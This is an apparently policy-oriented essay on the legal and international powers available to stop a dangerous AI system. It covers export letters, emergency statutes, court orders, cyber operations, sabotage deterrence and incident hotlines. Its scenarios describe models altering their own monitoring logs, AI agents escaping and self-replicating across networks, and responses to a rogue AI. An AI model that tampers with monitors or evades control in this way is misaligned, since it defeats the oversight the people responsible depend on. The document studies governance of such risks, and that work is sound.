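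| Close communications | Section 706 of the Communications Act | The President | Closing wired networks requires war or a threat of war | Hours | For wired networks, at most six months after the threat ends |
| Military cyber operation | Defence statutes, the Constitution and secret presidential policy | The President, or the Defense Secretary if the President has delegated | Mainly foreign targets | Hours if prepared, otherwise weeks or months | The President or Secretary ends it |
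| Armed force | An authorisation by Congress, or the President's constitutional power | The President | War Powers Resolution | Hours if forces are in range | After 60 days, or up to 90 for a withdrawal, unless Congress agrees |

The request, the directive to civilian agencies and a cyber operation against an attacking state rest on fairly settled law. Lawyers would dispute an order to a domestic developer, an order to a cloud company to drop an American customer, and any shutdown of the internet. They would also dispute a strike on a foreign data centre without congressional approval, unless the strike responded to an armed attack.

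### The order to Anthropic

The government has publicly tried the first two measures on an AI developer, both in June 2026. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to either fix a weakness in its Fable 5 model's safeguards or withdraw the model, and the company refused. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department ordered it to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

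This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The method is fast because Commerce can skip public consultation. The department had mostly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

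Lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a prompt and get an answer without seeing the model's weights, and that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. Commerce could reply that a rival that collects enough of Fable's answers can train its own model on them. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

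Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique found minor flaws other public models could also find. Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation* reports that Commerce later revoked the letter and that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

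The government has also put pressure on developers through reporting requirements and its own purchasing. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools after the company refused to allow unconditional military use of its models, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reports. The company lost a customer, but its models kept running. No administration is known to have cut off an American developer's cloud computing, closed a network because of AI or used force against a developer.

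### What the emergency statutes allow

When the President declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he can use powers that Congress has put in other laws, but he must name the ones he intends to use. The declaration alone does not let him stop an AI system. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. All the statutes described here are permanent except the Defense Production Act.

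The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It applies only in an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The President could use it to make an American cloud company drop a hostile state's AI agents, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Act is poorly suited to dealing with an American company's own model. It also exempts "informational materials", and a plaintiff has argued that this exemption covers what a model writes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise Trump's tariffs, so the government could not count on the Court to accept a new use of the Act.

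The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A creative reading of the Act might let the government block a dangerous training run by ordering so much of the developer's computing that none was left for it. A court could object that Congress wrote the Act to get things made. The original Act also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

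The Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September apparently extended the Act to 11 December. A Senate Appropriations Committee draft (2026) contained an extension. Trump invoked the Act for oil projects on 22 October (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Anyone planning to use the Act in an AI emergency should first check that it is in force.

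Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 sets two thresholds for closing communications facilities. Once the President has proclaimed a national emergency or a state of public peril, he may close radio stations and other devices that emit radio waves. To close a "facility or station for wire communication", he must proclaim a war or a threat of war. Franklin Roosevelt used the section to control radio after Pearl Harbor, but nobody has tested whether a wire facility includes an internet exchange or a data centre. Mobile phones and wireless routers emit radio waves, so the lower threshold might cover much of the internet, including the connections that people fighting the AI threat would need.

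CISA's emergency directives have a better record. Federal law lets the Homeland Security Secretary order civilian agencies to act against a substantial threat to their systems, and the Secretary has delegated this power to CISA. On Sunday 13 December 2020, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the compromised SolarWinds software immediately and report back by noon on Monday. It could issue a similar order if an AI agent entered a government network. It cannot give such orders to companies, states or the armed forces. The NSA's director has a similar power over the most sensitive federal networks.

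The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). After an incident, the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

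The bill was still in committee on 26 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a large gap in it. The bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack that its sponsors cite, which involved an unreleased model. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

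### Cyber operations and armed force

Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, requires the Defense Secretary to prepare military cyber operations and to carry them out "when appropriately authorized". Presidential policy determines who can authorise them. President Obama's 2012 directive generally required the President's approval for operations with significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a memorandum, NSPM-13, that let him delegate more of these decisions to the Defense Secretary. President Biden reportedly tightened the rules in 2022. The current version is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which operations against an AI system the Secretary could approve alone. Once an operation is authorised, the order follows the usual chain of command to the head of Cyber Command.

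Congress has approved one group of operations in advance. A 2018 law lets the President or the Secretary order Cyber Command to disrupt active cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The law would not cover an AI agent acting for nobody, even if it was running on a server in one of those countries, so the President would have to rely on his constitutional powers. The Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive operation.

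Inside the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally prevents the armed forces from enforcing the law, so the FBI would be a safer choice. In April 2021 a federal court issued a warrant that let the FBI delete attackers' code from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft's Exchange software, without telling the owners first. A similar warrant might let it remove copies of an AI agent from hacked servers, if the agent had left something that investigators could reliably identify.

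To use armed force, the President needs either Congress's authorisation or a sound claim to be acting under his own powers as commander-in-chief. Executive-branch lawyers have long argued that he may act alone if an important national interest is at stake and the operation is too limited to amount to a war. Many members of Congress disagree. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires him to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. He may take up to 30 more days if that is necessary to withdraw them safely.

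Presidents have often avoided the 60-day limit. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past day 60 by arguing that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities". A president could make that argument more easily about a cyber operation against an AI threat, because an operation run from the United States would not require troops abroad. A missile strike on a data centre would be over long before day 60.

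### Two o'clock on a Sunday morning

A company is training a frontier model in its own data centre in the United States. An employee has told the NSA's AI centre that the model has twice altered its monitoring logs. At 2 a.m. on Sunday, officials ask the company to stop. The chief executive refuses because her engineers think the monitoring software is faulty. So far, no one outside the company has been harmed.

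Officials could keep asking the company to pause the run, perhaps through the Commerce Secretary or the President. This takes minutes and might well work, since the company can usually resume the run later and would not want to explain a refusal after a disaster. Officials could not turn to a cloud provider, because the company owns the machines. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity quickly, and that if companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts.

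The Commerce Department could send another export letter by morning, but its lawyers would point out that a training run inside one American building exports nothing. At most, the letter could keep foreign employees from accessing the model, who might include some of the people best able to make it safe.

A Treasury order under IEEPA might be ready by mid-morning if someone had already drafted it, but IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and the lawyers would ask whether this one qualified. If the government ordered computing from the company under the Defense Production Act, the company would normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order. Section 706 of the Communications Act would not help, because the President would have to proclaim a threat of war before cutting any cables, and the training run does not need them.

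The Justice Department could telephone the duty judge and ask for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant an order lasting up to 14 days without hearing from the company if the government shows immediate and irreparable harm. With a sworn statement from the employee, the government might have an answer by Sunday afternoon. But the judge would probably first ask which law the company was breaking, and training a model that tampers with its logs is not a federal offence. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the government stop a rail strike by injunction without a specific statute, but that strike was already blocking the mail.

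If the model had broken into another firm's servers, the FBI could seek a warrant to search the data centre and seize machines as evidence of a crime. A judge can issue one by telephone and, for good cause, allow a search before the usual 6 a.m. start. Agents might enter within three or four hours. They would need probable cause to believe that someone had committed an offence, and hacking offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. The warrant might still let them seize machines before they knew whom to charge.

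The remaining option is an order from the President on his own authority. He could give it at 2:15 a.m., and federal agents could arrive within the hour. Lawyers would cite the precedent of 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so. Congress had considered authorising such seizures and chosen other remedies, much as it later let the requisition power expire.

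On these facts, the government could stop the run within about an hour, but its authority to do so would be very doubtful. It could instead ask a judge for an order, which it might get that afternoon or not at all. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help, because the company has not yet offered the model to anyone. If the company had rented the computers, the cloud provider could have suspended the account in minutes under its own terms of service.

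A state governor might be able to do more. California's emergency law lists cyberterrorism among the causes of an emergency and lets the governor commandeer private property, with compensation. It is doubtful whether an altered log would meet the law's test of "extreme peril". California's November proposals for a specific AI shutdown power would remove some of the doubt if the legislature adopts them and defines what would trigger the power.

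### The EU and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers that do not comply risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

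These powers are much clearer than an American export letter, and they would have been a natural basis for withdrawing Fable 5 from the European market. They would be less useful on the Sunday night, because the Act regulates models on the EU market and has few provisions for halting the training of an unreleased model. The Commission must also normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before imposing a measure, though in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

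British ministers have the broadest emergency power of the three. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King can make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can ban particular activities and confiscate property, so a minister could, within hours, order the training run to stop.

The Act allows emergency regulations only if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. The need must also be urgent, existing law must be too slow or too weak, and the measure must be proportionate. The altered logs might not meet these conditions, but an agent moving through hospital networks probably would. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses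 approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike the regulations down. No government has used these powers, even during the pandemic, so their speed is untested.

### Designing the powers against abuse

An official who can stop any AI system could use that power against a political opponent or a favoured company's competitor. The June letter raised that suspicion. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order in a post about having expelled the company from the Pentagon. Officials may have acted entirely on the security evidence, but they published no standard, so nobody could check whether another company would have received the same letter.

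A vague trigger causes this problem, and a more precise one would help the government too. If the law allowed a halt when, say, an AI system had resisted its operator's attempt to stop it, the judge on Sunday could check whether that had happened. A few days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. An assessment could take weeks, so it suits a decision about releasing a model better than an emergency. In an emergency, the halt could come first and the assessor could report within a few days.

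Secret drafts are another risk. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept presidential emergency action documents, orders that need only a signature. None has become public, though declassified papers about them show that early versions covered censorship and the detention of people thought dangerous. Writing orders in advance is sensible because officials would lose time drafting them from scratch in an emergency, as the Sunday case shows. But if Congress never sees the drafts, the first legal argument about them will take place during the emergency. The White House could show any AI drafts to the relevant committees in confidence and publish the legal reasoning without the operational details.

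Emergency measures also outlast their causes. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than 45 years. CISA did not close its 2020 emergency directive on SolarWinds until January 2026. An old directive about a software product does little harm, but a permanent AI emergency could leave a president with standing power over the companies that run much of the economy's software.

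### The record of the checks

Courts have blocked presidents' emergency measures, but at very different speeds. The steel companies won in 55 days, while the importers who challenged Trump's 2025 tariffs waited about a year for the Supreme Court. Judges rarely question whether an emergency exists and usually ask only whether the statute allows the measure. Export controls are especially hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from the ordinary procedure for suing an agency. A plaintiff that sued over the June letter on 23 June had to get around that exemption. Access was restored eight days after it sued.

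Congress has a weaker record. The National Emergencies Act originally let both houses end an emergency by a vote that the President could not veto. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that unworkable, so Congress changed the law, and it now needs a two-thirds majority to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Members can still demand explanations by letter, but their letters are not binding. A bipartisan group demanded the legal basis for the Anthropic order within six days, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls*.

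Inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within, work more slowly and sometimes find what others would miss. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had obtained telephone records with more than 700 letters claiming urgent circumstances, often when there was no emergency. These letters are a close precedent for the requests that officials might send to AI companies at night. The practice began in 2003, and the FBI abandoned it after the report. But a president can remove inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

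### Are these checks too slow?

People who favour a strong shutdown power argue that an AI agent could spread before a judge has read the application for a shutdown order. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), Lieu writes that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A wrongly halted company can claim compensation, but no court can undo the release of an uncontrollable system. Officials who expect a lawsuit may also hesitate when they should act.

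This is a good argument against requiring a judge's approval before every halt, but not against having a judge review the halt afterwards. US law already provides for this kind of review in urgent surveillance cases. The Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once, but must inform a judge and apply for a court order within seven days. Congress could likewise let a named official halt a training run for 72 hours when a defined trigger is met. The order would lapse unless a judge extended it, and the government would compensate the company if the judge found the halt unjustified. If the run used a hypothetical $3 million of computing a day, the wasted computing would cost at most $9 million over the 72 hours.

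A three-day halt could still spoil a rival's product launch, and an official could issue another order when the first one expired. The law should forbid a second halt based on the same evidence and require the official to send the reasons to Congress and the inspector general on the first day. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls the switch itself a security risk, so the law should also require that the order go to people at the company, who can verify it, rather than straight to its machines.

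Review afterwards would be of little use for measures that nobody can reverse. Before a strike on a foreign data centre, or a communications shutdown that could cut off hospitals, it would be worth delaying an hour to get the second signature and legal check that Betts and Waxman propose for nuclear first use. Automatic measures against AI agents that act within seconds leave no time for a judge to review each one, but Congress and judges can examine the rules for them months beforehand.

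## The strongest measures and how other states would react

A President with clear legal authority for a drastic measure would still need to know whether it would work and how other governments would interpret it. Foreign militaries would notice the most far-reaching measures within minutes, and some would look very much like the start of a war.

### Fighting an AI that has spread worldwide

Suppose an AI system has copied itself to computers in many countries and is about to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone. The country could release a specialised AI against the rogue system, shut down the global internet, or detonate nuclear weapons high above the earth.

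Vermeer proposes two kinds of specialised AI, both hypothetical. A "hunter-killer" would find and delete copies of the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would multiply quickly and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, though Vermeer is unsure that they could compete with it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that a hunter-killer would probably need as few constraints as the system it was chasing, so a government that had just lost control of one AI would be releasing another. Much simpler programs have already gone wrong in this way. Welchia, a worm released in 2003, broke into computers, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's repair, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's internal network.

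The internet has no single off switch because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network announces to others which addresses it can reach. A government can order its own operators to withdraw those announcements, as Egypt's did in January 2011. Most of the country went offline within hours and stayed offline for five days, although one provider that served the stock exchange kept working at first. Egypt had only a few operators, all under its jurisdiction. No government has that power over all the world's networks, and Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a rogue system, though copies of the system would probably keep spreading.

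Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running on its own machine. It would also cut off payments, hospital records and many telephones, including those of the engineers trying to end the emergency. When Facebook accidentally disconnected itself from the internet in October 2021, its engineers were slow to repair the fault partly because their tools and door locks depended on the network.

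A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can drive damaging currents through power lines and electronics on the ground. In July 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, and the radiation it left behind disabled several satellites. A burst at that height has a line of sight to about 15 million square kilometres, or a tenth of the world's land. Covering all the world's land would take at least ten bursts, and many more in practice because the areas they reached would overlap and the pulse is uneven. Some computers would survive underground or behind shielding, while water pumps and hospital equipment might not. Russia and China would also detect the missiles on their way up and would have good reason to think that a nuclear attack had begun.

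Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and the analysis gives a leader no dependable option. The specialised AI does not exist, the shutdown would be incomplete, and the nuclear bursts could start the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. Disrupting particular networks is the only of these measures that a government could use today with much control over the result, and it would need the network operators' cooperation.

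### Matching the measure to the loss of control

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, is meant to stop officials from using such measures too early. It covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He divides the cases where control could still be regained into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems may interact too quickly for people to intervene, or people may depend on them too heavily. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately works against human control. He sets out three classes of containment, based on how much disruption the incident justifies.

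| Class | Disruption | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic cut-offs; points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; separation of national networks | Closure of networks and data centres, with other countries' help |
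| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Several countries shut down or separate systems together | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. They act automatically and are easy to reset, and a breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. Against a hostile system, officials would take one step at a time, each needing approval from more senior people than the last. They would keep every step in force until they had verified that the threat was gone, because it would return if they restored the networks while working copies of the system remained.

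The night staff's incident would probably not be serious enough for this framework to apply as long as the developer could still stop its agents. If it could not, Class 0 measures would be the obvious first step.

The framework is most useful for small automatic measures, which companies and regulators can build now. The strongest measures depend on things that Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out, including detection, verification and international politics. A Class 2 shutdown could affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care, so he would require extremely high confidence before ordering one. He accepts that officials may not reach that confidence quickly. They would also have to decide whether they were facing an accident or an adversary while the evidence was still poor. An automatic breaker is unsuitable for nearly all Class 2 measures, because a false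 alarm would itself be a disaster.

Gruetzemacher's argument for resilience is more convincing. Food stocks, backup power and hospitals that can work offline would reduce the harm from a shutdown, so officials could order one on weaker evidence. In the earlier invented example, closing a network was worthwhile if the probability of a real emergency was above 20%. If better backups halved the $100 million cost of closing it, the threshold would fall to 10%. The same backups would help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so governments can justify them without agreeing on how large the AI risk is.

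### The threat of mutual sabotage

A government might also want to stop an AI that a rival state fully controls. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would deter any state from racing for dominance in AI. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

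The argument is that a state would lose if a rival built a superintelligent system first. A rival that kept control of the system might be able to dominate every other state, and one that lost control might endanger everyone. The state could not safely wait to see which happened, because AI systems that did their own research might improve very fast, so it would try to disable the project before it succeeded. The three authors also believe that large AI projects are easier to attack than to defend, and that a state that understood all this would see little to gain from a race. They present MAIM largely as a description of the situation the great powers are already in, though they also want governments to make it more stable.

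The actions they describe become steadily more serious:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly degrade the training of the model.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt a data centre's power or cooling.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre itself, which the authors think would probably be unnecessary.
5. The conflict spreads to things that have nothing to do with AI.

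Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), as in nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it knows the other can respond, and its own vulnerability helps to keep the peace. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, therefore suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people, and making the ladder of responses clear to rivals in advance. But while nuclear deterrence threatens devastating punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to interrupt an unfinished project, which the state may be able to restart.

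That difference weakens the deterrent. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 60% chance of noticing a secret project in time, and that sabotage would then work half the time. The project has only a 30% chance of being stopped. A leader who expected to gain lasting dominance might well accept those odds, although nobody would accept a 30% chance of losing several cities. Sabotage can work even at a closely guarded site, as the Stuxnet computer worm did when it damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. But Iran replaced the machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

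Critics first point to the difficulty of detection. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power lines but cannot show what the computers are training, and a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that intelligence agencies can learn a good deal about such large projects by other means, and that a state need not be certain before it acts. Their claim about intelligence is plausible for a programme that employs thousands of people at commercial companies. But a state that acts without certainty will sometimes attack a harmless project, which makes their reply less reassuring about stability.

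A country could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. Defenders of MAIM answer that the most advanced projects need enormous concentrations of chips and electricity, and that a rival would notice a long effort to protect them. They may be right for the next few years, but a credible threat gives states a reason to start dispersing now. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret nuclear programme.

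There is no obvious moment at which AI research becomes an intolerable threat, whereas everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI systems that conduct AI research with little human involvement, in a loop that speeds itself up. That is a sensible concern, but companies are automating their research gradually, so American and Chinese analysts could disagree about whether a laboratory had crossed the line. The laboratory's own managers might not be sure either.

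The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Under MAIM, the milder steps are meant to be enough, and fear of the later ones is meant to keep both sides from testing them. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the MAIM paper appeared. Burr and Kimball conclude from Cold War history that nuclear threats lost credibility once both sides could destroy each other, because carrying one out would have been suicidal. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres has some of the same weakness.

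MAIM is persuasive about why states would sabotage each other's AI projects. States will spy on a rival's AI if they fear it, and some will probably try to damage it. MAIM is much less persuasive as a way to keep the peace, particularly since the victim of secret sabotage might not realise it had been attacked. If a model suddenly began to tamper with its monitors, officials would have to consider a foreign attack as well as a fault in training. Sabotage might even cause a loss of control by damaging the safeguards along with the model.

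Governments also have slower and safer ways to hold a rival back. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but Xi and Trump still met three days later.

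### Able Archer, November 1983

A government can alarm a rival without threatening it. In early November 1983 NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Relations with Moscow were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet intelligence officers had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise attack, and an exercise would have been good cover for one.

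American signals intelligence then picked up an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland. The alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021). The natural response was to raise the readiness of American aircraft in Europe, but Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces there, decided against escalating. The exercise ended on schedule, and the Soviet alert ended too.

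Perroots was still troubled in January 1989, when he was about to retire as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and he wrote to senior intelligence officials asking what might have happened if his side had begun "a precautionary generation of forces", which means getting aircraft and weapons ready for use. His letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. In 1990 the board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It praised Perroots and found that he and his colleagues had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them how nervous Moscow might be.

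Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and that later accounts exaggerated the scare. A US intelligence estimate of May 1984 had reached a similar conclusion about Soviet fears, though the 1990 board thought it overconfident. Even on the sceptical view, American officers saw Soviet nuclear forces preparing during a NATO exercise and had to decide whether to prepare their own. If they had, each side would have had real evidence that the other was preparing its nuclear forces.

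The same thing could happen if the night staff's agents escaped and Washington raised the alert. Officials might recall military cyber teams, disconnect defence networks from the internet and move some leaders to other sites. These steps would protect the country from the agents, but a government would also take them before launching a cyberattack, to prepare for retaliation. Chinese analysts might see the steps before hearing of any incident, and if the agents had also entered Chinese networks, an American attack would seem to have started already.

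Perroots could hold back because nothing had happened to his own forces. A Chinese officer whose networks were failing would find that harder, so Washington would need to explain its actions early. Where possible, it could also choose a less alarming form of a measure, such as closing the networks that the agents had reached before touching those that serve the nuclear forces. Neither government should automatically match the other's alert level.

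### Hotlines and allied consultation

During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose a teleprinter rather than a telephone because written messages are easier to translate exactly and give leaders time to think. Operators test the link every hour.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the Americans were joining the war.

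A 1971 agreement is an even closer model for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither side had to admit fault or hand over a weapon's design. In 1987 they added permanent notification centres, which handle routine messages, such as notices of missile tests, and leave the hotline for leaders.

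Advance notice is useful only if it reaches the people monitoring for an attack. Norway had told Russia about a scientific rocket launch in January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

Allies need notice as well. A measure against an AI threat might close networks that they share or affect a data centre on their territory, and a rival that retaliated might choose an American base in Europe or Japan. Any NATO member can call for consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty if it believes its security is threatened. Poland did so when Russian drones entered its airspace in September 2025, and the allies met the same day. That is fast enough for a proposed strike on a data centre, but not for a network closure that has to happen within minutes. For the faster measures, allies would have to agree the conditions beforehand, as Canada and the United States once did for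 American fighters entering Canadian airspace. Allies can also help to establish the facts, since the logs that show where an agent came from may be in their countries.

### The US–China incident channel

The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The United States had proposed incident alerts a few days earlier, at trade talks in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the alerts would cover incidents that "pose a threat to national security", according to LB.ua's Ukrainian report *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

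The next exchange was due by November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said the two sides had confirmed 27 November. There is no public confirmation that they met that day.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times reported that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The White House had promised another "high-level exchange". Officials could perhaps count the Shenzhen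 meeting as one, but it did not settle how the channel would work.

ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover testing models before release, but China's summary of the plan did not mention this. EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. The two governments have agreed to pass warnings, but nobody outside them knows whether the channel is ready to use.

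Specialists disagree about the threshold for using a US-China AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo's trigger would work better, because a warning sent after a hospital has closed is too late to prevent a misunderstanding, and frequent minor notices would keep the channel's staff in practice.

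Triolo also points out that each government first needs a way to make its own companies report. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI did not recognise its own agents for nine days. If the victim had been a Chinese company, even the best channel between governments could not have carried an explanation during that time, and Beijing could have assumed the worst.

On the night staff's timetable, Washington could send a useful message by 3 a.m. It might read: "Agents from an American company's test have entered a private firm's servers. We have no evidence that any government directed them. The company is trying to stop them. We are recalling cyber staff for defensive work, and our nuclear forces are at their normal readiness. Please block the following addresses. We will write again at 5 a.m." This wording reveals nothing about the model's design, which matters because Triolo thinks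 the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

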